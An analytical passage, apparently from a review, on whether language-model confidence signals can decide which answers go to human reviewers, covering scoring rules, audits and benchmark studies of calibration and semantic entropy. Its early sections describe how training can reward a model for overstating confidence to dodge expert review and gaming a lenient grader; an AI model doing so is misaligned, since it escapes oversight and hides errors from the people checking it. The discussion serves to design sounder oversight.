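High review thresholds, which are needed when errors do more harm, are the hardest to protect against exaggerated confidence. If the break-even probability is 0.95, a model at that point can exaggerate only from 0.95 to 1, for an expected Brier penalty of just 0.0025. If the prize for approval is worth more than that, no fixed confidence threshold under the Brier score correctly separates the requests to approve from the rest. As a fallback, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only reports of exactly 1, and only some of the time. With a prize of 0.09,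 this approves only 2.8% of the requests that deserve approval.

The logarithmic score penalizes a report by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, so a suitable bar always exists. With a break-even probability of 0.95 and a prize of 0.09 in the log score's own units, the bar is about 0.997. A model would have to distinguish 0.99 from 0.997 in its reports, which seems a lot to expect when GPT-4 answered 0.9 for half of the examples in one of the studies above.

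### How training can create the prize by accident

None of this requires a model that plans to deceive anyone. All it takes is a training reward that rises with stated confidence.

Suppose that in an RLHF set-up, experts grade every answer with a stated confidence below 0.7 and a cheaper model grades the rest. Both pass all correct answers. The experts reject all wrong answers, but the cheaper model passes 60% of them. Each passing answer earns one point. On questions that the policy gets right half the time, answers with low stated confidence earn an average of 0.5 points, and those with high stated confidence earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The policy produces both kinds of answer while it explores, and training then favours the confident ones, because the set-up unintentionally rewards avoiding expert review with an extra 0.3 points.

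The prize for avoiding review here is 0.6 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. It is 0.06 for answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.48 for answers that are right 20% of the time, so with a lenient grader the prize is largest for the answers that most need review. Lovén and Tarkoma assume the prize is the same for all agents.

Adding a Brier score may not help if the cheap grader decides whether unreviewed answers are right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but for those answers it rewards the model for predicting whether the grader will pass them. In this example, the grader passes the answer 80% of the time. If the model honestly reports 0.5, the answer goes to the experts and the average penalty is 0.25. If it reports 0.8, the answer avoids expert review and the average penalty is 0.16.

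The reward can also affect signals that the model doesn't write out. If disagreement among samples triggers review, the policy gets more reward when all its samples agree, whether or not they are right. If the experts score answers more generously than the automatic check does, the policy instead gets more reward by looking unsure, and the review queue fills with answers that didn't need review.

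### What the remedies cost

The overseer can accept the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold to the reserve. This works if the report serves only to decide who gets approval. It fails if someone else relies on the reported confidence, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's example of a clinician reading a triage score.

The overseer can instead shrink the prize by giving accuracy more weight or making approval less rewarding. In the example, cutting the prize from 0.09 to 0.01 moves the reserve from 0.7 to 0.5, and no agent exaggerates by more than 0.1. To cancel the prize completely, the overseer must charge the agent exactly what each approval is worth to it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every mechanism that makes honesty the best policy amounts to a proper score minus this charge. As long as a reserve exists, the charge makes reports honest but doesn't improve decisions. A flat charge wouldn't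 work with the lenient grader, where the prize varies from answer to answer. A charge of 0.3 cancels the prize for answers that are right half the time, but would reward understating confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time.

Random audits address the cause more directly. Experts grade some of the answers above the bar, chosen at random whatever confidence the model stated. Suppose they audit 5% of these answers. A wrong answer that the cheap grader accepts earns one point if it isn't audited, so the team sets its reward to −19 if it is. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, the same as if an expert had graded every answer, so the policy no longer gains by avoiding review. But a rare reward of −19 makes training noisy, and audits take reviews away from low-scoring answers. A team with 200 reviews that uses 50 for audits has 150 left for the answers most likely to be wrong.

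Chan proposes a related scheme for experts in general, which replaces the scoring rule with flat pay and a penalty for failing an audit. The expert's report then affects only the expected penalty, so reporting truthfully is best. The scheme assumes that the chance of failing an audit grows with the gap between the report and the true probability, but in practice, grading one answer shows only whether it was right. Chan also admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. A negative reward can do this during training, but a penalty can't change the reports of a deployed model that no longer learns.

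Chan's main result concerns forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict, for which proper scores no longer reward truthful reporting. Suppose the outcome's probability moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the forecaster reports. A forecaster who believes the probability would otherwise be 0.8 then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.9. Review can cause a similar problem if experts correct a low-confidence answer and the team then scores the confidence against the corrected version. A model that gave a truthful report of 0.3 would receive a penalty of 0.49 because the corrected answer counts as right. The team should score the confidence against the original answer.

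Finally, the team can reward the report separately from the answer, using expert grades for a random sample and grading answers without regard to the stated confidence. Researchers have tried this with scoring-rule rewards and with "confessions", in which a model earns a separate reward for disclosing its own faults. The expert grades cost money, and the balance between the two rewards matters because a model rewarded only for its report can get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero.

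### Grading that pays for guesses

A model can also signal low confidence by declining to answer, but the usual way of grading discourages that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues trace the first false statements to pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word and can't reliably tell some false statements from facts. They then examine why later training doesn't remove these errors.

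Their answer is that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while leaving the question blank "guarantees a zero", as co-author Santosh Vempala says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model, but it was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more often and made fewer errors.

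Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, and zero by declining. Multiplying the first amount by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a 1-point penalty, o4-mini would score at most −0.5 points per question on SimpleQA.

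This is Chow's rule expressed as exam scoring. In the $5 and $100 example, releasing a right answer saves $5 compared with review, and releasing a wrong one loses $95, so the penalty would be 19 points.

The penalty is also closely related to the Brier score. If it is scaled so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, a model that answers whenever the target t is below its reported confidence r gets a total, over all targets from 0 to 1, of r − r²/2 if it is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. This total is minus half the Brier penalty for reporting r, plus half a point if the answer is right, which doesn't depend on r. The Brier score therefore gives the model a reason to report its exact confidence truthfully, while a penalty at one target only gives it a reason to be truthful about whether its confidence is above or below t.

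Like Chow's rule, the penalty works as intended only if the model accurately judges its own chances of being right. A benchmark's penalty also affects a model only if developers train and select models to do well on that benchmark. In the same article, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, warns that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to payoffs stated in the prompt. The prompt asks for a confidence score, lists five principles such as telling the truth, and announces +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than declining when confidence is above 0.7. When a model declined, the researchers made it guess to see whether it would have been right.

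On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without the prompt and got 53% of those wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. A model that correctly judged its chances of being right and followed the payoffs would have been wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered.

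An overseer could have done slightly better by asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence in each answer, ranking the answers by confidence, and accepting the same number from the top, which gave an error rate of 32%. The I-CALM prompt narrowly beat this ranking method on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It also beat it on Llama-3-8B, with an error rate of 52% compared with 57% for the ranking. Zong and colleagues report an average gain of 28.7% over the ranking method in how well the models chose which answers to withhold, but most of that gain comes from Llama.

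They also announced some extreme payoffs to GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should make the model decline unless it is more than 99% sure, but the error rate among its answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Offering 40 points for declining cut the error rate to 28.5%. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so a model that followed the payoffs would never have answered. GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. An overseer therefore can't count on an announced penalty to set a model's threshold. A reward applied in training doesn't depend on the model heeding an announcement, because it changes the weights directly.

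## Benchmark tests of stated confidence and token probabilities

Using a model's confidence to choose answers for review can help only if that confidence gives some indication of which answers are wrong. Researchers usually check this on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. They record the model's answer and a confidence score for each question, mark the answer right or wrong, and measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

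Free-text answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers matched, because requiring an exact match would have marked too many right answers as wrong.

Instead of AUROC, the obvious measure of separation, many studies use one that I will call average selective accuracy. They rank the answers by confidence, compute the accuracy of the top few, then of slightly more, and so on until all are included, and average these accuracies. The result depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on the ranking. With random confidence scores, a model that gets 90% of the questions right still gets about 0.90, and one that gets half of them right gets about 0.50. Some papers average the error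 rates instead, which gives one minus the same number.

### Early tests of P(True) and stated confidence

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school word problems (GSM8K), short Python functions, and Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. In almost every case, larger models were better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. The gap between accuracy on all answers and accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5 also widened with model size. Larger models did better even though their answers were harder for models of every size to judge than small models' answers were.

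By 2023 the most widely used models were chatbots that companies had tuned with human feedback, and several of them returned no token probabilities. Tian and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat to state the probability that their answers were correct. They compared these stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They also tried a prompt that asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the most probable guess as the answer. The table gives their results for ChatGPT on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that target common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

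| Questions | Measure | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ECE | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | Average selective accuracy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SciQ | ECE | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SciQ | Average selective accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Average selective accuracy | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

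On trivia and science questions, asking ChatGPT for four guesses made its confidence far better calibrated but hardly changed how well it ranked the answers, so a team with a fixed review budget would have gained almost nothing. For some models, stated confidence also did worse than confidence estimated from sampled answers. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's average selective accuracy was 0.84 with stated confidence and 0.92 with sampling, and Llama-2-70B-Chat's was 0.79 and 0.87.

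Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, measured AUROC directly and got more discouraging results. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight question sets, with subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. The average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, 0.55 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4. GPT-4's AUROC ranged from 0.52 on counting objects, barely better than guessing, to 0.81 on GSM8K.

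The figures are low partly because the models used so few different confidence values. Most were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and Xiong and colleagues think the models may be imitating the way people write about confidence. Suppose 120 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence below 90% and another 500 have exactly 90%. A team that can review 200 answers would check the 120 and then have to pick the other 80 at random from the 500.

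In the extreme case, Xiong and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K, and it got 93.6% of the problems right while stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, a good score, but its AUROC must be 0.5 because its confidence never varied. Prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between them shrank without the model getting better at spotting its errors. The same could happen whenever a new model is more accurate than the last, so a falling ECE is weak evidence that a review trigger has improved.

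The best models have improved since these tests and now get most exam questions right. On *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, GPT-4o answered 73.6% of questions correctly and OpenAI's later o3 Pro answered 94.6%. Many models now reason at length before they answer, which affects what their token probabilities mean. Researchers have started to compare signals that take a lot of compute with signals that take little, and to score confidence by the decisions it leads to as well as by its calibration.

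### What token probability measures

A high token probability means that a word fits the words before it. In Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", each word can have a high probability because it follows naturally from the last, but the sentence is false. The wording problem described earlier can do the opposite and give a low score to a fact the model has high confidence in.

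Kadavath and colleagues removed the wording problem for multiple-choice questions by showing the model all the options, labelled with letters, so that it only had to produce a label such as "(B)". In this format, the probabilities of their largest models were well calibrated, even on difficult question sets. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the text of the option. However, few of the answers that experts review come with lettered options.

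Reasoning before the answer can push the answer's probability close to 1. For example, a model might correctly answer 42 to a word problem in 60% of its attempts and answer 48 in the rest. In a failed attempt, the model has already written "24 + 24 = 48" by the time it states its answer, so it only has to copy the 48, and the token probability is close to 1. The same happens with 42 in a successful attempt, so right and wrong answers get nearly the same score. The informative number is 0.6, the chance that a new attempt ends in 42, which an operator can estimate by running several attempts. Token probabilities earlier in the reasoning may reflect some of this uncertainty, but they also reflect uncertainty about wording.

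Reasoning can also make stated confidence less reliable. When Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT reason before answering trivia questions, instead of giving its answer and probability immediately, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.11 and its average selective accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

### P(True) compared with plain likelihood

P(True) requires an extra pass through the model. To justify this, it should outperform the probabilities the model has already computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two on five small open models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters), using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

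Phalod's models chose among answer options instead of writing answers. For each option, the software computed the log-probability of every token in the option's text, given the question, and either added these up (the sum score) or averaged them (the average score). It then converted the scores of all the options into shares that add to 1. It took the option with the largest share as the model's answer and that share as the confidence.

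Whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged can change which option scores highest. If option A is one token with a log-probability of −2, and option B is four tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, A has the higher sum (−2 against −4) but B has the higher average (−1 against −2). Averaging stops long options from losing just because they are long, but it can give a high score to a long phrase whose later words are easy to guess from its earlier ones.

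Phalod got P(True) by showing the model the answer picked using the average score and asking whether it was correct. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which P(True) did best. The acceptance rows show the largest share of answers a user could have accepted while keeping the error rate among the accepted answers within the limit.

| Questions | Measure | Average score | Sum score | P(True) |
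|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | AUROC | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accepted at 10% error | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Accepted at 20% error | 2.6% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | Accepted at 10% error | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Accepted at 20% error | 0.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |

On the science questions, P(True) was clearly worth the extra computation for this model. For Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model, it also had a better AUROC than the sum score, but it allowed only slightly more answers to be accepted at a 10% error rate. With P(True), 7.3% of Phi-2's answers could be accepted, compared with 6.1% with the sum score. For the smaller Qwen model, the shares were 9.6% and 9.4%.

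On TruthfulQA, the signal that takes no extra computation performed best. With P(True), a user could have accepted only three answers in a thousand at a 10% error rate. TinyLlama, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.36, which means that its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. A team that reviewed its lowest-scoring answers would probably have found fewer errors than one that checked answers at random. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned a popular misconception will both give it as an answer and judge it to be true. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but points out that the two question sets differ in several ways.

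The sum score also picks better answers than the average score, apart from any advantage in measuring confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the sum score had an error rate of 23.5% on the 80% of answers it ranked highest. Even if all the remaining answers had been wrong, its total error rate would have been 38.8%, below the 39.8% for answers picked by the average score. Phalod applied P(True) only to the answers picked by the average score, so the comparison understates how well P(True) might do with the better ones.

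These acceptance figures are optimistic for anyone planning to release answers without review. They use the cutoff that turned out best after the test answers were marked, and a cutoff with a statistical guarantee would have to be stricter. A 10% error rate is also high. In the earlier example, where a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong should go to a reviewer.

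The fifth model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its P(True) was worse than guessing on the science questions, with an AUROC of 0.46. But it also answered only 27.8% of them correctly, hardly better than choosing among the four options at random. The model had no room to reason in this test, so its results are poor evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

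### What stated confidence is worth to a user

AUROC ignores the scale of confidence scores, and ECE ignores how they rank answers. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which is based on what a user gains by relying on stated confidence. The user accepts every answer whose stated confidence is at least a threshold t. An accepted answer earns one point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and a withheld answer earns nothing, as in the exam scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues. BAS is the average payoff over all values of t between 0 and 1.

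For an answer with stated confidence s, this average is s if the answer is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. Like the Brier score, BAS is a proper scoring rule. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would score negative infinity, so any practical version has to cap confidence just below 1, and the size of a very negative BAS depends partly on the cap.

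A user who accepts no answers has a BAS of zero, which is a useful reference point. A model that is right with probability p overall and assigns confidence p to every answer scores p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is a second reference point. If a model's BAS is no higher than this second score, its confidence gives the user no information beyond its overall accuracy.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions) and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and to state their confidence in each answer. The table compares three of the models with the constant forecast, which I calculated from their accuracy.

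| Test | Model | Right | BAS | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 0.02 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.01 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MedQA | GPT-oss-120b | 91.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 11.7% | −5.06 | 0.01 |
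| AIME | GPT-oss-120b | 75.0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |

All twelve models had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so a user who didn't know which threshold to choose would have done better, on average, by ignoring all their answers. The medical scores are good mostly because the models are accurate. GPT-4o's stated confidence was no more useful than knowing that it gets 91% of such questions right. The mathematics results for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120b, are the most encouraging, because their confidence was much more useful than knowing their accuracy alone. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the uncertainty on both scores is about 0.2.

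The rankings show a similar pattern. If a ranking is random, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage should be about the same as the overall error rate. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average was 0.76 and its overall error rate was 0.79. For xAI's Grok-3, the figures were 0.65 and 0.67. On AIME, GPT-oss-120b's average was 0.05 and its overall error rate was 0.25, so the answers with the lowest scores would have been a good place for reviewers to start.

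Wu and colleagues used a validation set of graded answers to fit a correction that raises or lowers stated confidence to match observed accuracy, without reversing the order of the scores. On SimpleQA, this cut Llama 3.3's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.02. But assigning every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would also have given a BAS of 0.02. All four other models they corrected finished within 0.01 of the BAS of a constant forecast. The corrected numbers no longer misled the user, but they contained little information about which answers were correct. Under any strict threshold, practically every answer would go to people for review.

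Changing the prompt helped similarly. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25, and it improved the scores of all five models that Wu and colleagues tested this way. Accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence stayed about the same. This matches what Tian and colleagues found in 2023. The prompt is therefore useful to a team that reviews every answer below a fixed confidence threshold, but nearly useless to one that reviews a fixed number of answers.

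BAS does distinguish between some models that the older measures score almost the same. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranking quality, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 100%. Those errors get past even a very high threshold, so the difference matters to anyone whose errors have serious consequences. The benchmark did not include any GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model, and these may not behave like GPT-4o.

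### Asking which of two answers the model trusts more

If models are bad at stating their confidence as a number, they might be better at comparing their confidence in two answers. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) gave a model two different questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They repeated this with several random partners for each question, then used the results to rank the questions by confidence, much as chess federations rank players from their games.

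One of their methods is the Elo rating from chess. Every question starts with 1,000 points. In each comparison, the question the model prefers gains points and the other loses the same number. That number is fixed when the two ratings are equal, smaller if the preferred question was already rated higher, and larger if it was rated lower. After several passes through all the comparisons, the ratings rank the questions with few ties.

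Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice sets, using 250 questions from each. The best ranking method gave higher average selective accuracy than directly stated confidence for all five models. It raised the average from 0.76 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B and from 0.84 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, but by only 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already good at stating its confidence. It also beat a method that combines the answers and stated confidences of 15 samples by an average of 1.7 percentage points, though it did very slightly worse for Claude.

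The gains varied by subject. On college chemistry, Llama's average selective accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.75. On CommonsenseQA, the comparisons scored 0.87, below the sampling method's 0.92. Letting GPT-4o reason about which answer it was more confident in made the results slightly worse, partly because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

The comparisons take 5 to 15 extra calls per question, about as many as sampling. They rank the answers but don't give the probability that each is right, even when an answer has a numerical rating such as 1,100. The ranking is therefore better suited to choosing a fixed number of answers for review than to reviewing every answer below a threshold. A new answer also can't be ranked without other answers to compare it with.

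### Prompts, answer formats and the mix of questions

A published AUROC depends on the model, prompt and questions used, so a team that copies a method from a paper still has to test its own prompt. On TruthfulQA, Phalod tried two wordings of the P(True) question, one of which presented the task as an audit. For the smaller Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.62 with the audit wording and 0.55 with the other. Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts for stated confidence and found that none was consistently best.

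Answer format also matters. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely. The robot planner KnowNo, described earlier, depends on such an option. Phalod, Godoy, and Shrivastava and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and Xiong and colleagues left out summaries and open-ended questions. None of these tests shows whether a single confidence score would help a reviewer find one false claim among twenty in a summary.

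The mix of questions can make a signal look much better than it is. Godoy's results are the most favourable of these studies. He gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian entrance exams, each under three prompts, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 10 with each of the 270,900 answers. Answers with the two lowest levels of uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. Godoy concludes that uncertain responses could show people where to look for errors.

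But the questions differed greatly in difficulty. The models got 93.9% of the 1,275 human sciences questions right and 62.7% of the 759 mathematics questions. Accepting every human sciences answer without any confidence signal would therefore also have given an accuracy above 90%. Godoy does not report an AUROC, but a rough calculation from his figures gives about 0.75 on these two groups combined, and exactly 0.5 within each, for a score based only on whether a question was about human sciences or mathematics. The combined figure is higher than GPT-4's average in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, even though the score does not depend on the answer. The models may also have seen many of the questions in training, because the exams are public and some go back to 1981.

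To test how much of a model's confidence is just a judgment of difficulty, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their comparisons without showing GPT-4o its answers, asking only which of the two questions was harder. Average selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, so seeing the answers helped. But judging the questions alone came within 2.1 points of the usual method, in which GPT-4o states its confidence directly.

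Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, its predictions carried over well to arithmetic (AUROC 0.93, compared with 0.86 on new trivia questions) but poorly to Python functions (0.69), school word problems (0.62) and Lambada (0.61). They also compared two smaller models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted chance of success was 46%, and the second model's was 41%. The models had therefore mostly learned how hard a question is for models in general, and only a little about what each of them knew.

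Knowing which questions are hard still helps a team with mixed work, because it sends more of the mathematics to reviewers and less of the history. It helps much less when a team's questions are all of one kind, such as contract dates or tax calculations. To find out how useful a signal is for those questions, the team has to grade a sample of its own answers and compute the AUROC separately for each kind of question.

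## Benchmark tests of disagreement among repeated samples

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that the token probability of a single answer doesn't show. After grouping the answers by meaning, the operator can score how much they disagree in two common ways.

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times when a company was founded, and it answers 1987 six times, 1978 three times and 1989 once. The simplest score is agreement, the share of samples in the largest group, which is 60%. Semantic entropy also counts the smaller groups. Here it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). If all ten answers agree, it is 0. The two scores can rank questions differently. A 6–4 split has the same 60% agreement as six matching answers and four that all differ, but the entropies are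 0.67 and 1.23 nats.

Entropy is calculated per question, so all three years in the example have the same value, 0.90. A high value is a reason for the operator to send the question to a reviewer, but it doesn't show which year is right.

### Voting, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

In self-consistency voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, the operator samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. In the same year, Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among samples to detect false statements. It needs no reference facts or access to the model's internals. Tan, Sun and colleagues point out in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) that methods of this kind assume consistent answers are more likely to be right.

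Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question and used GPT-3.5 to compare them. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris" when the question asks for that capital. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The main version weights the groups by token probability. A simpler version, which counts the answers in each group as in the example above, performed about as well.

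Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, simple mathematics and questions people had typed into Google. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy did about equally well on small and large models, while P(True) improved with size, so the gap between the two might be narrower on today's models.

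The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts, where a reviewer needs to know which claim to check. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims and labelled them true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was true. But once the researchers had withheld the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly better at choosing further claims to withhold.

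Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, as it may be after learning a common misconception.

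### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues measured how badly detection fails on self-consistent errors. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. For each model, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one set and none in the other. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the SciQ school science questions.

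| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe plus a second model's | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across four models and two benchmarks, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others.

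Much of that fall follows from how these errors are defined. Errors that repeat on every sample have an entropy of about zero, which is the best possible score, so a right answer can at most tie with them. If all of these errors scored exactly zero and 92% of the right answers did too, the AUROC would be half of 92%, or 0.46. The drop for P(True) is more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use P(True) to select the errors. When asked directly whether an answer is right, a model is also worse at recognising the errors it repeats.

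Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a growing share of errors as models get larger. Based on the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were. A majority vote can't correct these errors either, so using votes as training labels would reward them.

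A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. This method takes one pass through the second model instead of a new set of samples, but it requires graded answers and access to both models' weights.

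Even a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. Larger second models raised it to 0.869 and 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's probe, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

Misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.64, and a probe trained on the benchmark's own labels had 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95, about as good as a classifier based on the activations.

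Cho and colleagues tested the probes on right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark, but a reviewer would check the model's own answers. If they scored semantic entropy on the same answers, the test put it at a disadvantage, because semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three sets, depending on the model.

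### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Tan and colleagues left open why models repeat their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined one possible cause, the long reasoning that many models now write before answering. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups usually also differ in their training. But Qwen3 has a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters both ways, and added four models from other families to see whether the pattern was specific to Qwen.

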